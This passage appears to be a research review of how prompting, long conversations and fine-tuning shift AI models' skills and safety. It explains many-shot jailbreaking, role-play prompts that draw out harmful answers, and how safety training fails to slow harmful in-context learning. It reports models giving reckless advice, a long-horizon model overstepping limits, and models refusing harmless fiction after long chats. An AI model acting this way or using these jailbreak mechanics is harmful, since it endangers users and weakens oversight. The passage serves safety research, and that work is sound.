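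Pope describes a mechanism in which the first-order effect of training a model to perform an action in some circumstance is to make similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. This applies to good and bad actions alike. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea to pretraining and finds that text about AI in the training data can make a model's conduct better or worse. The paper disputes the common assumption that pretraining produces a neutral base for later stages to shape, and cites evidence that models tend to revert to behaviors learned in pretraining.

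Together these points suggest a different explanation for results in which adaptation weakens safety. Developers usually train safety late, on a narrow range of cases and with relatively little data, so further training can easily disturb it. If that is the whole explanation, a skill trained the same way should weaken just as much. A developer could test this by ending a model's training with two equally small sets of examples, one on declining requests for malware and one on writing dates in an unusual house style. A customer would then fine-tune the model on recipes. If the refusals fade and the dates stay correct, something about safety makes it especially fragile, but if both fade by about the same amount, the limited training is enough to explain the loss. Grammar would be an unfair comparison because almost every sentence in pretraining reinforces it.

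By the same reasoning, good conduct should grow stronger when it appears in the adaptation data. Shao and colleagues' coding agent filled its memory with strategies from ordinary software tasks, and after adapting it refused far fewer risky requests. If its memory had also recorded well-judged refusals, the agent should have continued to refuse more of these requests. Composer's drift toward clarifying questions also fits this reading, although in that case misdirected feedback reduced the model's usefulness rather than its safety.

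But even if adaptation itself favors neither skills nor values, the gap between them can widen when the usual data are lopsided. Users keep and reward completed work, while a declined request leaves little for a system to learn from. A company that retrained its model on successful sessions would then collect thousands of examples of compliance and very few of refusal. The result might look the same as if experience corrected skills but not values, but it would be much easier to fix, because the company could change the mixture of data.

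More fundamentally, the data don't determine which actions count as similar. On AXRP, Pope described an agent that learned to run through mazes with cheese in the upper right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent still ran to the corner. The cheese had always been in that corner during training, so the data were consistent with learning to seek either one. Alex Turner's group later found that the agent had learned some of both. It went to the cheese when it was nearby and otherwise headed for the upper right. Pope finds this reassuring because the agent kept behaving as it had in training. It is less reassuring for a developer who wants to strengthen one particular trait, because a set of polite refusals might teach a model to recognise dangerous requests, or only to be polite, or to turn away anyone who mentions chemistry. Pope also accepts that effects are harder to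 predict when models learn from earlier models' output over many rounds.

### How closely people supervise the learning

Byrnes tries to reconcile the optimists and the pessimists in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. The optimists assume that a system is robustly motivated to be obedient, helpful or harmless, and point out that this motive can guide it in many situations. The pessimists ask whether the motive will last once the system is generating ideas, selecting among them and building on the results, since each round changes its options and even the concepts it thinks with. Byrnes suggests that the two sides partly have different levels of supervision in mind. If people take part in nearly every step, they can give their opinion of each new option as it arises, so the system's understanding of what they want stays up to date. A system that works alone for a long time meets options that nobody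 has given an opinion on.

People mostly use language models in the supervised way, and Byrnes thinks many optimists are extrapolating from that use, which Byrnes expects to change. For example, an AI chief executive would be of little use unless it could keep working things out in new fields, where its developers couldn't foresee what it would discover.

Optimists might answer that an obedient system could work alone and still be inventive only about its assigned problem, such as designing a protein. Soares has argued that open-ended discovery requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its aims. Byrnes is undecided on this point. Another hope is that developers will find a good concept inside a trained model and make it the system's explicit goal, an option the imaginary designer of early humans didn't have. Byrnes grants that this might work, but the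 goal would have to survive repeated waves of new ideas without any correction, and there is no precedent for that. Overall, Byrnes leans pessimistic.

Supervision varies even within one route of adaptation. A user who pastes in five examples can read all of them, while a prompt that includes retrieved web pages may contain text that no one at the company has seen. Cursor's staff noticed Composer's falling edit rate, which was a visible fault in the product, but they might have missed a subtler change in honesty. Fine-tuning on harmless data is a difficult case for Byrnes's account, because a deployer could read and approve every example and the model could still lose some of its safety training. Supervision therefore has to cover how the model behaves after an update as well as what goes into the update.

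### What each view predicts

None of these writers predict the results of particular experiments, but their arguments imply some predictions. If experience corrects skills and leaves values alone, harmless fine-tuning shouldn't change refusals much. The view that alignment keeps pace implies the same. A large fall in refusals would count against both views, at least in their simplest forms, and in favour of the view that adaptation has no direction of its own. Experiments in which a system learns from results would distinguish the first two views much better, because people who think alignment keeps pace expect the evidence that improves skill to improve supervision as well.

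The no-direction view has its own weakness. Whatever a model does, somebody can probably find a pattern in the data to explain it afterwards. In a good test, researchers would therefore state in advance what the data should strengthen, then change the data and check whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

| Kind of adaptation | Experience corrects skills but not values | Alignment keeps pace | Adaptation has no direction of its own |
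| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts with many examples | Skill rises with useful examples. Refusals stay about level, and existing flaws in values remain. | Skill rises, and the model also reads the user's intent better. Refusals of harmful requests hold or improve. | Conduct follows the examples. Harmful answers raise harmful compliance, and well-judged refusals lower it. |
| Long conversations | The model corrects factual and practical mistakes as they cause trouble. A tendency to flatter or foster dependence goes uncorrected. | The model learns more about what the user wants, so its conduct holds steady or improves. | Conduct moves toward whatever fills the conversation. Safety rules and other early instructions fade at similar rates. |
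| Fine-tuning on harmless data | The trained skill improves and refusals stay about level. | The trained skill improves and refusals hold, because the data contain nothing against them. | Refusals fall about as far as an equally thin skill that the data don't exercise. Adding examples of good conduct prevents much of the loss. |
| Learning from results | Skill improves most here, and the gap widens. Shortcuts that succeed persist even if nobody intended them. | People use the same results to judge conduct, so alignment improves along with skill as long as someone is checking. | The outcome depends on what earns reward. Rewarding shortcuts strengthens them, and rewarding good conduct strengthens that. |

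## Does learning from examples in the prompt raise skill and harmful compliance alike?

Learning from examples in the prompt is the easiest kind of adaptation to study, because researchers choose every example the model sees. They can swap harmful examples for harmless ones and keep everything else the same, which makes it a good way to test the view that adaptation does not inherently make a model's behavior better or worse.

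### How the effect grows with the number of examples

Much of the mathematics comes from work on harmful examples in 2024. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how the probability of a harmful answer rose with the number of harmful examples in the prompt. The models they tested, such as Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but the formula they fitted is still useful:

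−E[log P(harmful answer after n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

To get the left-hand side, take the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, take its natural logarithm, reverse the sign and average over many test questions (E stands for the average). A large value means that harmful answers are very unlikely, and zero means that they are certain. The symbols on the right are:

- n, the number of shots.
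- C, which sets the starting level. If K is zero, C is the value after a single shot, so a higher C means a safer start.
- α, the exponent, which sets how quickly the value falls as examples accumulate. At α = 0, extra examples would have no effect.
- K, the level that the value approaches as n grows without limit. With K = 3, for example, the typical probability of a harmful answer would never rise above about 5%.

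If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Logarithms also show changes that a count of harmful answers would miss. If the probability of a harmful answer rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with 1,000 requests would probably find no harmful answers either time, but the logarithm of the probability would change a great deal.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of law on six sets of ordinary questions, on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. They also built a simplified mathematical model in which a network averages the information from all its examples. As the number of examples n grows, the average becomes more stable and the model's remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. They did not check whether real networks work this way, but they warned that if the same circuits handle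 both harmful and useful learning, it may be hard to block the harmful kind without damaging the useful kind.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning share a mechanism, but it doesn't show how the capability-alignment gap changes, because two curves can have the same form and very different exponents. The tests also used different models. The ordinary questions went to the base model for Anthropic's Claude 2.0, before its safety training.

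Larger models often had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted well. These results don't establish that scale speeds up only harmful learning, because the maths and misconception results came from an older family of models and the formula had more parameters to fit.

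### How much protection safety training adds

Safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start (a higher C in the formula). It did not lower α, even when the training data included prompts full of harmful examples, and it did not significantly change K. A safety-trained model therefore still learned from harmful examples about as fast as before.

If K is zero and safety training doubles C, reaching a value that used to take n shots will take m shots, where 2C·m^(−α) = C·n^(−α). This gives m = 2^(1/α)·n. For several invented values of C, the table shows how many shots are needed to bring the average down to 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

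| Exponent α | Shots needed when C = 8 | Shots needed when C = 16 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | twofold |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64 | fourfold |
| 0.25 | 256 | 4,096 | sixteenfold |

The same increase in C protects a model that learns slowly from its prompt much better than one that learns fast. If larger models learn faster, developers have to raise C by a larger factor to get the same protection. The protection also depends on how many examples fit into the context. Context windows in early 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, far too few for 4,000 examples, but by early 2024 the largest experimental windows held 10 million. Research from 2025 found that context length can itself weaken refusals, so the number of harmful examples may not explain the whole effect.

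### Examples as evidence about the task

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation of why training might change the starting point and leave the speed of learning alone. They treat the model as if it were working out which of several tasks it faces. Each task has a prior, which is its probability before the model has seen any examples. Every example then shifts the odds towards the tasks that make such an example likely. With two possible tasks, Bayes' rule gives

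odds after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ

where r is how many times more likely each example is under one task than under the other.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the task being "answer harmful requests" rather than "refuse them", and each harmful example is four times as likely under the first task as under the second. Five examples multiply the odds of answering by 4⁵, or 1,024, making the two tasks about equally likely. If more safety training raises the starting odds against answering to a million to 1, it takes ten examples to reach the same point. The extra training lowers the prior but doesn't change how much each example shifts the odds.

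Arora and colleagues tested this idea on small networks. They trained the networks from scratch on artificial text from five random processes, then trained them further on text from only one. Modest amounts of this further training sharply lowered the priors on the other four processes but left the networks' knowledge of them mostly intact, so examples could bring the suppressed behaviour back. The larger networks needed more training before their priors moved. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, changed the networks' knowledge more, but it also damaged their knowledge of the process it was supposed to favour.

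They also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, one with instruction training and one without. The trained version started with a lower prior probability of complying with harmful requests and of showing three undesirable personality traits, but enough examples overcame the priors in both versions. The trained version was also generally better at learning from examples, except on the harmful requests. So the training appears to have helped useful learning more than harmful learning, though it did not prevent the latter.

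The Bayesian law predicts a smaller benefit from extra safety training than the power law does. In the example above, training doubled the logarithm of the odds against harmful answers, which doubled the number of examples needed from five to ten. Under the power law, doubling C multiplies that number by four when α is 0.5 and by sixteen when it is 0.25. The available data don't establish which law is more accurate. Across seven Gemma and Llama models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, and most comparisons between the laws were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but only in the small artificial networks. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

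A later version of the account allows each new example to count for less than the one before. With it, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, closely predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on held-out data (correlation 0.98). They used examples of someone answering yes-or-no questions in character. Three characters were psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic. Two others held beliefs unusual for a chatbot but not necessarily harmful, such as that life has no meaning. In every case the model's answers followed an S-shaped curve as examples were added, changing little at first, then shifting rapidly and finally levelling off. A developer who tests a model with only a few examples could therefore see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that more would be safe.

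On this account, harmful examples and well-judged refusals influence a model in the same way, as evidence of how to behave. But a safety-trained model already refuses most harmful requests, so harmful examples can change its behaviour far more.

### Bad examples that affect other subjects

A model that learns from a narrow set of bad examples can begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers first found it after fine-tuning, and Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt can also cause it. They tested models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. With 16 narrow examples in the prompt, between 1% and 24% of answers to harmless, unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. In some cases two examples were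 enough. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and having models write out their reasoning did not reliably prevent misalignment.

Afonin and colleagues suggest that the model faces a conflict between following its context and behaving safely. When they tested this, telling models to prioritise safety reduced the misconduct, and telling them to prioritise the context increased it. Both results fit the explanation, but the first is weak evidence for it, because telling a model to put safety first would probably reduce misconduct whatever the cause.

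In a follow-up, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reading bad advice from the effect of treating it as a pattern to follow. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice at a time, presenting the same advice either as the assistant's own behaviour or in documents for the model to consult. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice and asked 64 questions each time. The model gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time when the advice appeared as its own behaviour and 0.6% of the time when it appeared in documents. For reckless advice about extreme sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%.

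Some of the 64 questions involved money or physical danger, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 35 that did not. The finance results were still 28.6% and 1.1%. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home after seeing bad advice presented as its own behaviour, but suggested learning some of the language and gradually building a community after reading the same advice in documents.

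In the comparison that matters most for the capability-alignment gap, they told the model to continue in the manner of its material and gave it either the reckless financial advice or safe advice of the same length on the same topics. It gave misaligned answers 54.3% of the time after the reckless advice and never after the safe advice. They told the model to adapt to its context in both conditions, so adaptation alone can't explain the misaligned answers. However, the safe advice could not have improved the score, because without that instruction the model gave no misaligned answers after either kind of advice.

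For deployed systems, the source of the examples may matter as much as their content. A model that searches the web will read some bad advice. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues with retrieved documents, 26% of the finance documents and 46% of the sports documents were harmful, but only 1.0% and 2.6% of Gemini's answers were unsafe when it treated the documents as evidence. An agent's record of its own past actions looks more like behaviour to continue than evidence to weigh. A bad habit in that record might therefore spread more easily than bad advice on a web page, although the study did not test stored memory.

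### Differences between current models

The same experiment gave very different results on other models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after financial examples, and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none in a small screening test with 32 answers per condition. A model with a true rate of 5% would still have about a one-in-five chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32 attempts, so the test rules out a rate like Gemini's but not a rate of a few per cent.

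More examples did not always increase misalignment either. With one set of financial examples, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, because the model refused more often as the prompt grew longer. Liu and colleagues caution that the particular examples or the length of the prompt could explain the fall. Even so, the result shows that the 2024 power law doesn't reliably predict the behavior of every current model, particularly its answers to unrelated questions, which the law was never meant to describe.

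Developers' own reports are broader but less precise. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a developer's account of how it tested a model), Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports safety results comparable to those of Sonnet 4.6. These results are useful checks on how a model behaves in use, but conversations of several turns mix the effect of examples with persuasion, changes of subject and much else, so they don't show whether newer models learn more slowly from bad examples.

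A model that ignored its prompt would also do well on such tests, but it would be much less useful. Ideally, a model would learn from the useful parts of a prompt and resist the harmful parts. Experiments with mixed examples show that some models can already do this to a degree.

### What harmless examples do

The examples people put in a prompt usually show an assistant helping with an ordinary task. A model might learn from them how to do the task, or it might learn to help with any request, even a harmful one. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), Dai and Patel tested this by mixing examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests and with harmful ones. They gave four open models 1,404 harmful requests, each with two different random selections of examples.

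For all four models, Dai and Patel rejected the hypothesis that a harmless example raises harmful compliance as much as a harmful one, as it would if the model learned only that the assistant always helps. They then held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. The table shows what their fitted equation implies when the number of harmless examples rises from 0 to 31.

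| Model | Change in the odds of harmful compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | down by about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | down by about 46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | no clear change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | up by about 12% |

The harmless examples were general requests with almost no connection to safety, yet they made two of the models considerably safer. Dai and Patel suggest that such examples evoke a model's usual character as a helpful and harmless assistant. Recent examples had more influence, but the harmless examples came first in these prompts, so adding more of them did not weaken the harmful ones by moving them further from the final question. The small rise in GPT-OSS-20B matters less than it may seem, because the model rarely complied with harmful requests under any mixture.

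The effect of harmless examples depended heavily on the stage of training. OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from several points in its training, so Dai and Patel could run the same test on each. In the version that had learned only from example answers, 31 harmless examples in the prompt raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. The effect disappeared after preference training and stayed absent in the finished model. So harmless examples can make a model less safe, but ordinary training can remove this weakness. This evidence comes from only one family of models, so it is unclear how general the result is.

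The experiment also gave direct evidence that a model can learn a useful skill from a prompt, at least a very simple one, without also learning to comply with harmful requests. In one test, every example answer opened with the word "Answer:". Llama copied this opening in 86.9% of its refusals of harmful requests, while Gemma almost never did.

These results seem to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that a memory of ordinary software tasks nearly halved a coding agent's refusals. This may be because the harmless examples in Dai and Patel's prompts were general conversations, while the agent's memory and the later harmful requests both concerned code. An agent could learn from a record of completed coding tasks to finish whatever coding task comes next. If so, a harmless example is riskier when it resembles a request the model should decline and doesn't show where to stop.

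### Examples of good conduct

Developers can also put refusals in the prompt. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes in-context defence, which places several harmful requests and safe refusals before the user's question. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) traces the wider idea of improving safety through context to 2023, when researchers added safety reminders to a model's standing instructions.

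Good examples can help only a little when the prompt also contains many bad ones. When Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers fell only from 61% to 54%. The Bayesian account would predict roughly this, since the bad examples outnumbered the good ones by about ten to one. But a written warning placed before and after the examples cut the share to 2%, which the number of examples can't explain. Telling the model directly what to do seems to affect it much more than adding another example, as Afonin and colleagues' instruction to put safety first also suggests.

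Good examples can make a safety instruction less effective. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of standing instruction on several models. One gave the model a role, such as being a safe assistant, and the other gave it the task of producing safe responses. Adding a few examples raised the safety rate by an average of 2.0% (up to 4.5%) with the role instruction, but lowered it by an average of 6.6% (up to 21.2%) with the task instruction.

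Wang and colleagues think the examples reinforce the model's role but draw its attention away from a task instruction. The argument about attention is incomplete, because a network has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the words in its context, so extra examples should take some away from a role instruction too. The different results for the two instructions are more convincing than the explanation, and they are a good reason for developers to test instructions and examples together.

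A model may also write its own good examples. *RAPO* (2026) treats the safety judgements in a model's reasoning as a kind of in-context alignment, because each judgement becomes part of the context for the final answer. One sentence of judgement may not be enough against a prompt designed to mislead, just as a few refusals were not enough against 205 harmful examples.

Good examples also help less once a model already behaves well. Anil and colleagues found that after enough supervised training on harmless answers, adding more examples of such answers to the prompt no longer made them more likely. Examples therefore have the most room to help in situations that training never covered. The imagined purchasing agent that split its large orders was in such a situation. An example in which the agent adds up the split orders, finds that they exceed £10,000 and asks for approval would give it information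 that its delivery records lack.

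## Do character and safety drift over long conversations and work sessions?

Researchers who study examples in a prompt choose what the model sees, but in a long conversation the context fills with the user's messages and the model's own replies, which nobody selects. These can draw the model away from the character that its developers trained or its standing instructions assigned, which researchers call persona drift.

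Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model now long out of date, talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own standing instruction, such as to reply always in French or to be very happy. In every round, the researchers also gave one copy a fixed test question in place of its partner's message, and a short program scored the answer, for example by detecting its language. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own instruction within the eight rounds and began to follow its partner's, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

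Li and colleagues suspected fading attention. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the standing instruction is

π(t) = Σ α(t, i), summed over the tokens i of the instruction

where α(t, i) is the weight on token i when the model writes token t. If a model spread its attention evenly, an instruction of 50 tokens would have a 10% share after 500 tokens and a 1% share after 5,000. In a smaller Llama model, the share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. So the other speaker's words seem to matter more than length alone. Li and colleagues called this a hypothesis, since they had shown only that attention and obedience fall together. A method that boosted attention to the instruction did give a better balance of obedience and performance than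 two other remedies, which supports the idea a little.

### Locating the assistant in a model's internal activity

Training teaches a chatbot to act as a helpful assistant, so it has a character even without standing instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this default character can drift too. The study used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, because its method needs access to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

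They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and oracle. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five differently worded instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They discarded the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the role. They made another vector from answers in which the model behaved normally.

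Next they looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models it ran from roles like evaluator and consultant at one end to roles like bard and ghost at the other, and the models agreed closely on how the roles lined up (correlations above 0.92). The normal assistant sat almost at the end with the consultants. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a simple difference:

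v = average activations in normal answers − average activations across all roles

A model's position on this axis shows how close it is to its usual character. To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted some of v while the models were answering. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity, and Qwen sometimes invented a birthplace and years of work experience for itself. Pushing it towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that relied on role play. Before its assistant training, Gemma had nearly the same main directions, so that training seems to have selected a character that pretraining had already formed.

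### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 playing the user. For each pairing, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. Messages that revealed emotional distress tended to cause drift, as did demands that the model describe its own experience. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in character.

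The user's latest message had the most influence on the AI's position in its next reply. A statistical model given only the text of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the AI had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that drift doesn't accumulate. If each message pushed the AI a little further from wherever it already was, the message should predict the movement better than the position. The earlier conversation still matters, because it affects what the user writes next. For example, someone who has talked about loneliness for an hour sends different messages from someone who has just arrived.

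Drift could also reverse. In one test, Qwen started in the role of a criminal information broker and answered unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. Changing the subject can apparently undo much of this kind of drift, whereas the effect of harmful examples in a prompt grows as a power law with the number of examples.

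To relate drift to harm, Lu and colleagues had the models answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then a harmful question. The further a model was from the assistant end in its first answer, the more often its second answer was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and the choice of role explains some of the rest. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Because the researchers assigned the roles, the experiment doesn't directly measure the harm from drift that arises on its own. A few simulated conversations suggest that this harm can be serious. In one, Qwen gradually came to support an isolated user's decision to withdraw from everyone else.

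### What limiting the drift did to harm and skill

Activation capping stops a model from moving too far from its usual character. At each chosen layer of the network, it applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the layer's activations, ⟨h, v⟩ is their position on the axis (with v scaled to length 1), and τ is a floor that the researchers set near the assistant's typical position. If the floor is 10, the rule leaves a position of 12 unchanged and raises a position of 7 to 10 by adding 3v to h.

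Lu and colleagues tested capping in Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that used an assigned role to draw out harmful answers. Capping cut the share of harmful answers by nearly 60%, although Anthropic, which helped run the research, puts the cut at roughly 50% in its summary. Scores for instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the floor, so capping may work less well elsewhere.

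The steady test scores are the most interesting result for the capability-alignment gap, because they show that a model's willingness to do harm can change a good deal while its skills stay the same. A widening gap is therefore possible, but the scores don't show that ordinary drift produces one, because nobody tested the models' maths after a long therapy-like conversation. All three models are also well behind the current frontier, and none reasoned step by step in these tests, though Qwen can when that mode is on. The researchers switched it off.

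### Refusals after a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured character, instruction-following and safety over the same conversations. It tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 families. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and was also tested without an assigned character. The conversations ran to just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection of chatbot logs. Half were interviews with the character, and the other half were everyday requests from real users, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked a full set of test questions at each one.

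The assigned characters faded, especially in the conversations about everyday tasks, and the model's default character replaced them. By the last round, the number of word patterns that set a character's answers apart from the default model's had fallen by 41%.

Models refused unsafe requests more often as conversations went on. At the start, a model playing a character was more likely to answer such a request than the same model without a character, and the difference shrank as the model drifted out of character. In the interviews, models also began to refuse harmless requests more often. When asked how to stage a massacre for a television show, Gemma at first gave dramatic advice in character, but after 102 rounds it refused to help even with fiction.

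Instruction-following changed less consistently. During the interviews, answers to general instructions slowly improved towards the default model's level. During everyday tasks they improved at first and then got worse, with or without an assigned character. Scores on a test of exact requirements, such as using four different conjunctions, also fell during everyday tasks, but most of the changes on that test were not statistically significant. The refusal results are more reliable than the results for general instructions, because the judge model agreed with a human rater almost perfectly about what counted as a refusal (a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only slightly about which of two general answers was better (0.12).

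These results suggest that how well a safety rule lasts through a long conversation depends on where it is kept. Refusals that a developer trained into the weights returned as the assigned character faded. But a rule that exists only in the standing instructions, such as a pharmacy's rule against discussing doses, may fade as the characters did. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test such rules, but Li and colleagues' results with ordinary instructions support this possibility.

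### Long coding sessions

Coding agents work for much longer than most chatbots. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, with consent, from 29 users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions contained between 28 and 2,484 user turns. At various points, the researchers copied the state of a session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. A judge model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means the session's content caused drift.

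The first test covered 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of them. Among the Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Opus 4.1 had practically none. In tests in September 2026, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none, so some newer models still have the problem.

Over all 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Text from an unrelated session, or the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. Agents regularly compact a long session by replacing its history with a summary. Across 169 compactions, this neither removed the drift nor made it worse. These results agree with Lu and colleagues' evidence against drift accumulating steadily.

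The average size of the effect is much less certain. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165 points, but scores from judges in other model families differed even on its sign. Combining the judges gave a gap of about 1% of the scale. The differences between models were more robust than the average.

The benchmark also captures a mild form of drift. A fresh model might say that it has no preferences, and the same model after hours of work might say that it likes Python. This departs from its trained manner but is hardly dangerous. Ding and colleagues did find some practical problems. After the real session, four Anthropic models more often added unwanted text when asked for a single command and nothing else, and several models from other companies wrote far longer answers. Newer models often did almost perfectly on such tests.

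In another test, three models chose the details of their next tool call more accurately when their context came from the real session than when it came from an unrelated session of the same length. Ding and colleagues attribute this to useful information about the task, such as file paths and error messages, and not to the drift. The finding is fragile, because when they counted missing and unreadable calls as failures, the gain was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Still, it suggests that a long context can make an agent better at its current task.

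### What OpenAI has reported from use

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, because "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". For example, the model might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

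This seems to contradict the rise in refusals that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found, probably because the conversations were different. Their unsafe questions followed unrelated talk of recipes and holidays, which made them easy for a model to recognise. In OpenAI's example, the whole conversation is about the user's distress, and Lu and colleagues saw the most drift in conversations of that kind. The topic of a conversation appears to matter more than its length.

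Training has reduced the weakness. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on long conversations chosen for being likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give starting rates for these improvements, so they don't show how many unsafe responses remain. The update taught the model to use earlier warning signs when interpreting a later request, so the information in a long conversation can make a model safer if its developer trains it to use that information.

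When agents work alone for long periods, their persistence affects both capability and safety. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), greater persistence led a model to finish more work but also to overstep limits more.

### What happens to skill over the same lengths

The best-known evidence on skill comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025). The study split 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, maths and summarising, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will take a boy to get ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. The study tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 conversations.

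When the instruction was split across messages, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving it all at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in a single message, so rewording was not the main cause. Two messages were enough to produce the effect.

The researchers ran every task ten times, which let them measure a model's skill and consistency separately. They used its 90th-percentile score as the measure of best-case skill, and the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores as the measure of unreliability. Best-case skill fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task on a good run, but their bad runs became much worse.

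Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to answer too early, fill in missing facts with guesses and then rely on their own wrong answers. When the user repeated all the facts in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still well short of the 93% it reached with the full instruction. This is some evidence against the view that experience corrects skills, which implies that a model will fix practical mistakes over a conversation. But the test isn't decisive, because the simulated users supplied facts without complaining about wrong answers, so the models had no failing code or angry customer to learn from.

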